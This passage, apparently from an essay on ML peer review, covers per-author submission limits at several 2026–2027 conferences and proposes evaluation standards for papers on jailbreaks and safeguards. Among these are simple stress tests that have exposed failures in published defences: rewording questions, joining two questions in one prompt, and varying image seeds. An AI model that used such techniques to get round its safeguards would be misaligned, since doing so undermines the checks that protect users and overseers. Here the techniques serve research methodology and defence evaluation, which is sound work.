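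Other conferences have set lower limits. For 2027, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 papers per author, or three for anyone without an earlier acceptance at AISTATS, ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows five. Its program committee, in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), also requires a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's public list of submissions nevertheless showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, more than twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received. Submissions can still rise under a per-author limit because the number of authors is not limited. The reported jump in submissions to ICLR 2027 suggests the same, though nobody knows how many papers either conference would have received without its limit.

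These limits can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Cao, Li and colleagues found mathematically that, with more than three authors, a conference can't reject papers purely for exceeding the limit without harming innocent co-authors. Early-career researchers may suffer most if they write with someone very prolific. ICLR acknowledges that qualified reviewers may now offer to put their names on papers they didn't work on, so that newcomers can submit more than one. It plans to share data on the results.

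In 2026, ICML targeted near-duplicate submissions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that an author's submissions on related topics must cite and discuss one another. If someone submits many small variations on the same idea, ICML may reject every paper by any of the authors involved. This could discourage a lab from splitting its work on one safeguard into four papers, but it doesn't prevent a lab from submitting papers on four different safeguards after testing each only lightly.

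### What reviewers and organizers could require

Beyer and colleagues think good practice will spread only if the whole publishing system supports it. They ask authors to learn the current standards, reviewers to consistently reject papers that ignore them, and organizers to write them into the reviewing rules. The rules should be mandatory and specific to each subfield, because researchers are less likely to take general advice seriously when it doesn't fit their work. For papers on jailbreaks and defences, the requirements could include a margin of error for every success rate, more than one automated judge, and a human check of perhaps 100 answers.

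In 2026, NeurIPS tried to give each area chair papers from a single subject, and it planned forums where chairs would agree on standards for their own fields before the submission deadline. These forums would give researchers who study safeguards a way to settle what counts as a convincing test, but NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published any standard for their work.

The handbook's general rules are more lenient than Beyer and colleagues would like. Authors must complete a checklist, but the handbook tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. It also says that authors may lack the computers to run large experiments at short notice, and that reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations. The rules are lenient because authors would have more reason to hide weaknesses if every admitted one led to rejection, and because a strict rule about adaptive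 attacks would exclude some groups that can't afford good ones.

A compromise would be to require only tests that almost any group can run, such as rewording questions, putting two questions in one prompt, or trying several random seeds for each picture. These simple changes have already exposed failures in published methods. Outside testers or shared agents could then run the more demanding attacks on the safeguards that people want to use. Papers whose safeguards had passed only the required tests would have to limit their claims to ordinary users.

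Even requirements that take little effort can become a routine that authors learn to pass. Organizers could change some of the tests each year and ask authors to show that their attack finds a planted weakness like those Zimmermann and colleagues used. Reviewers could check this quickly.
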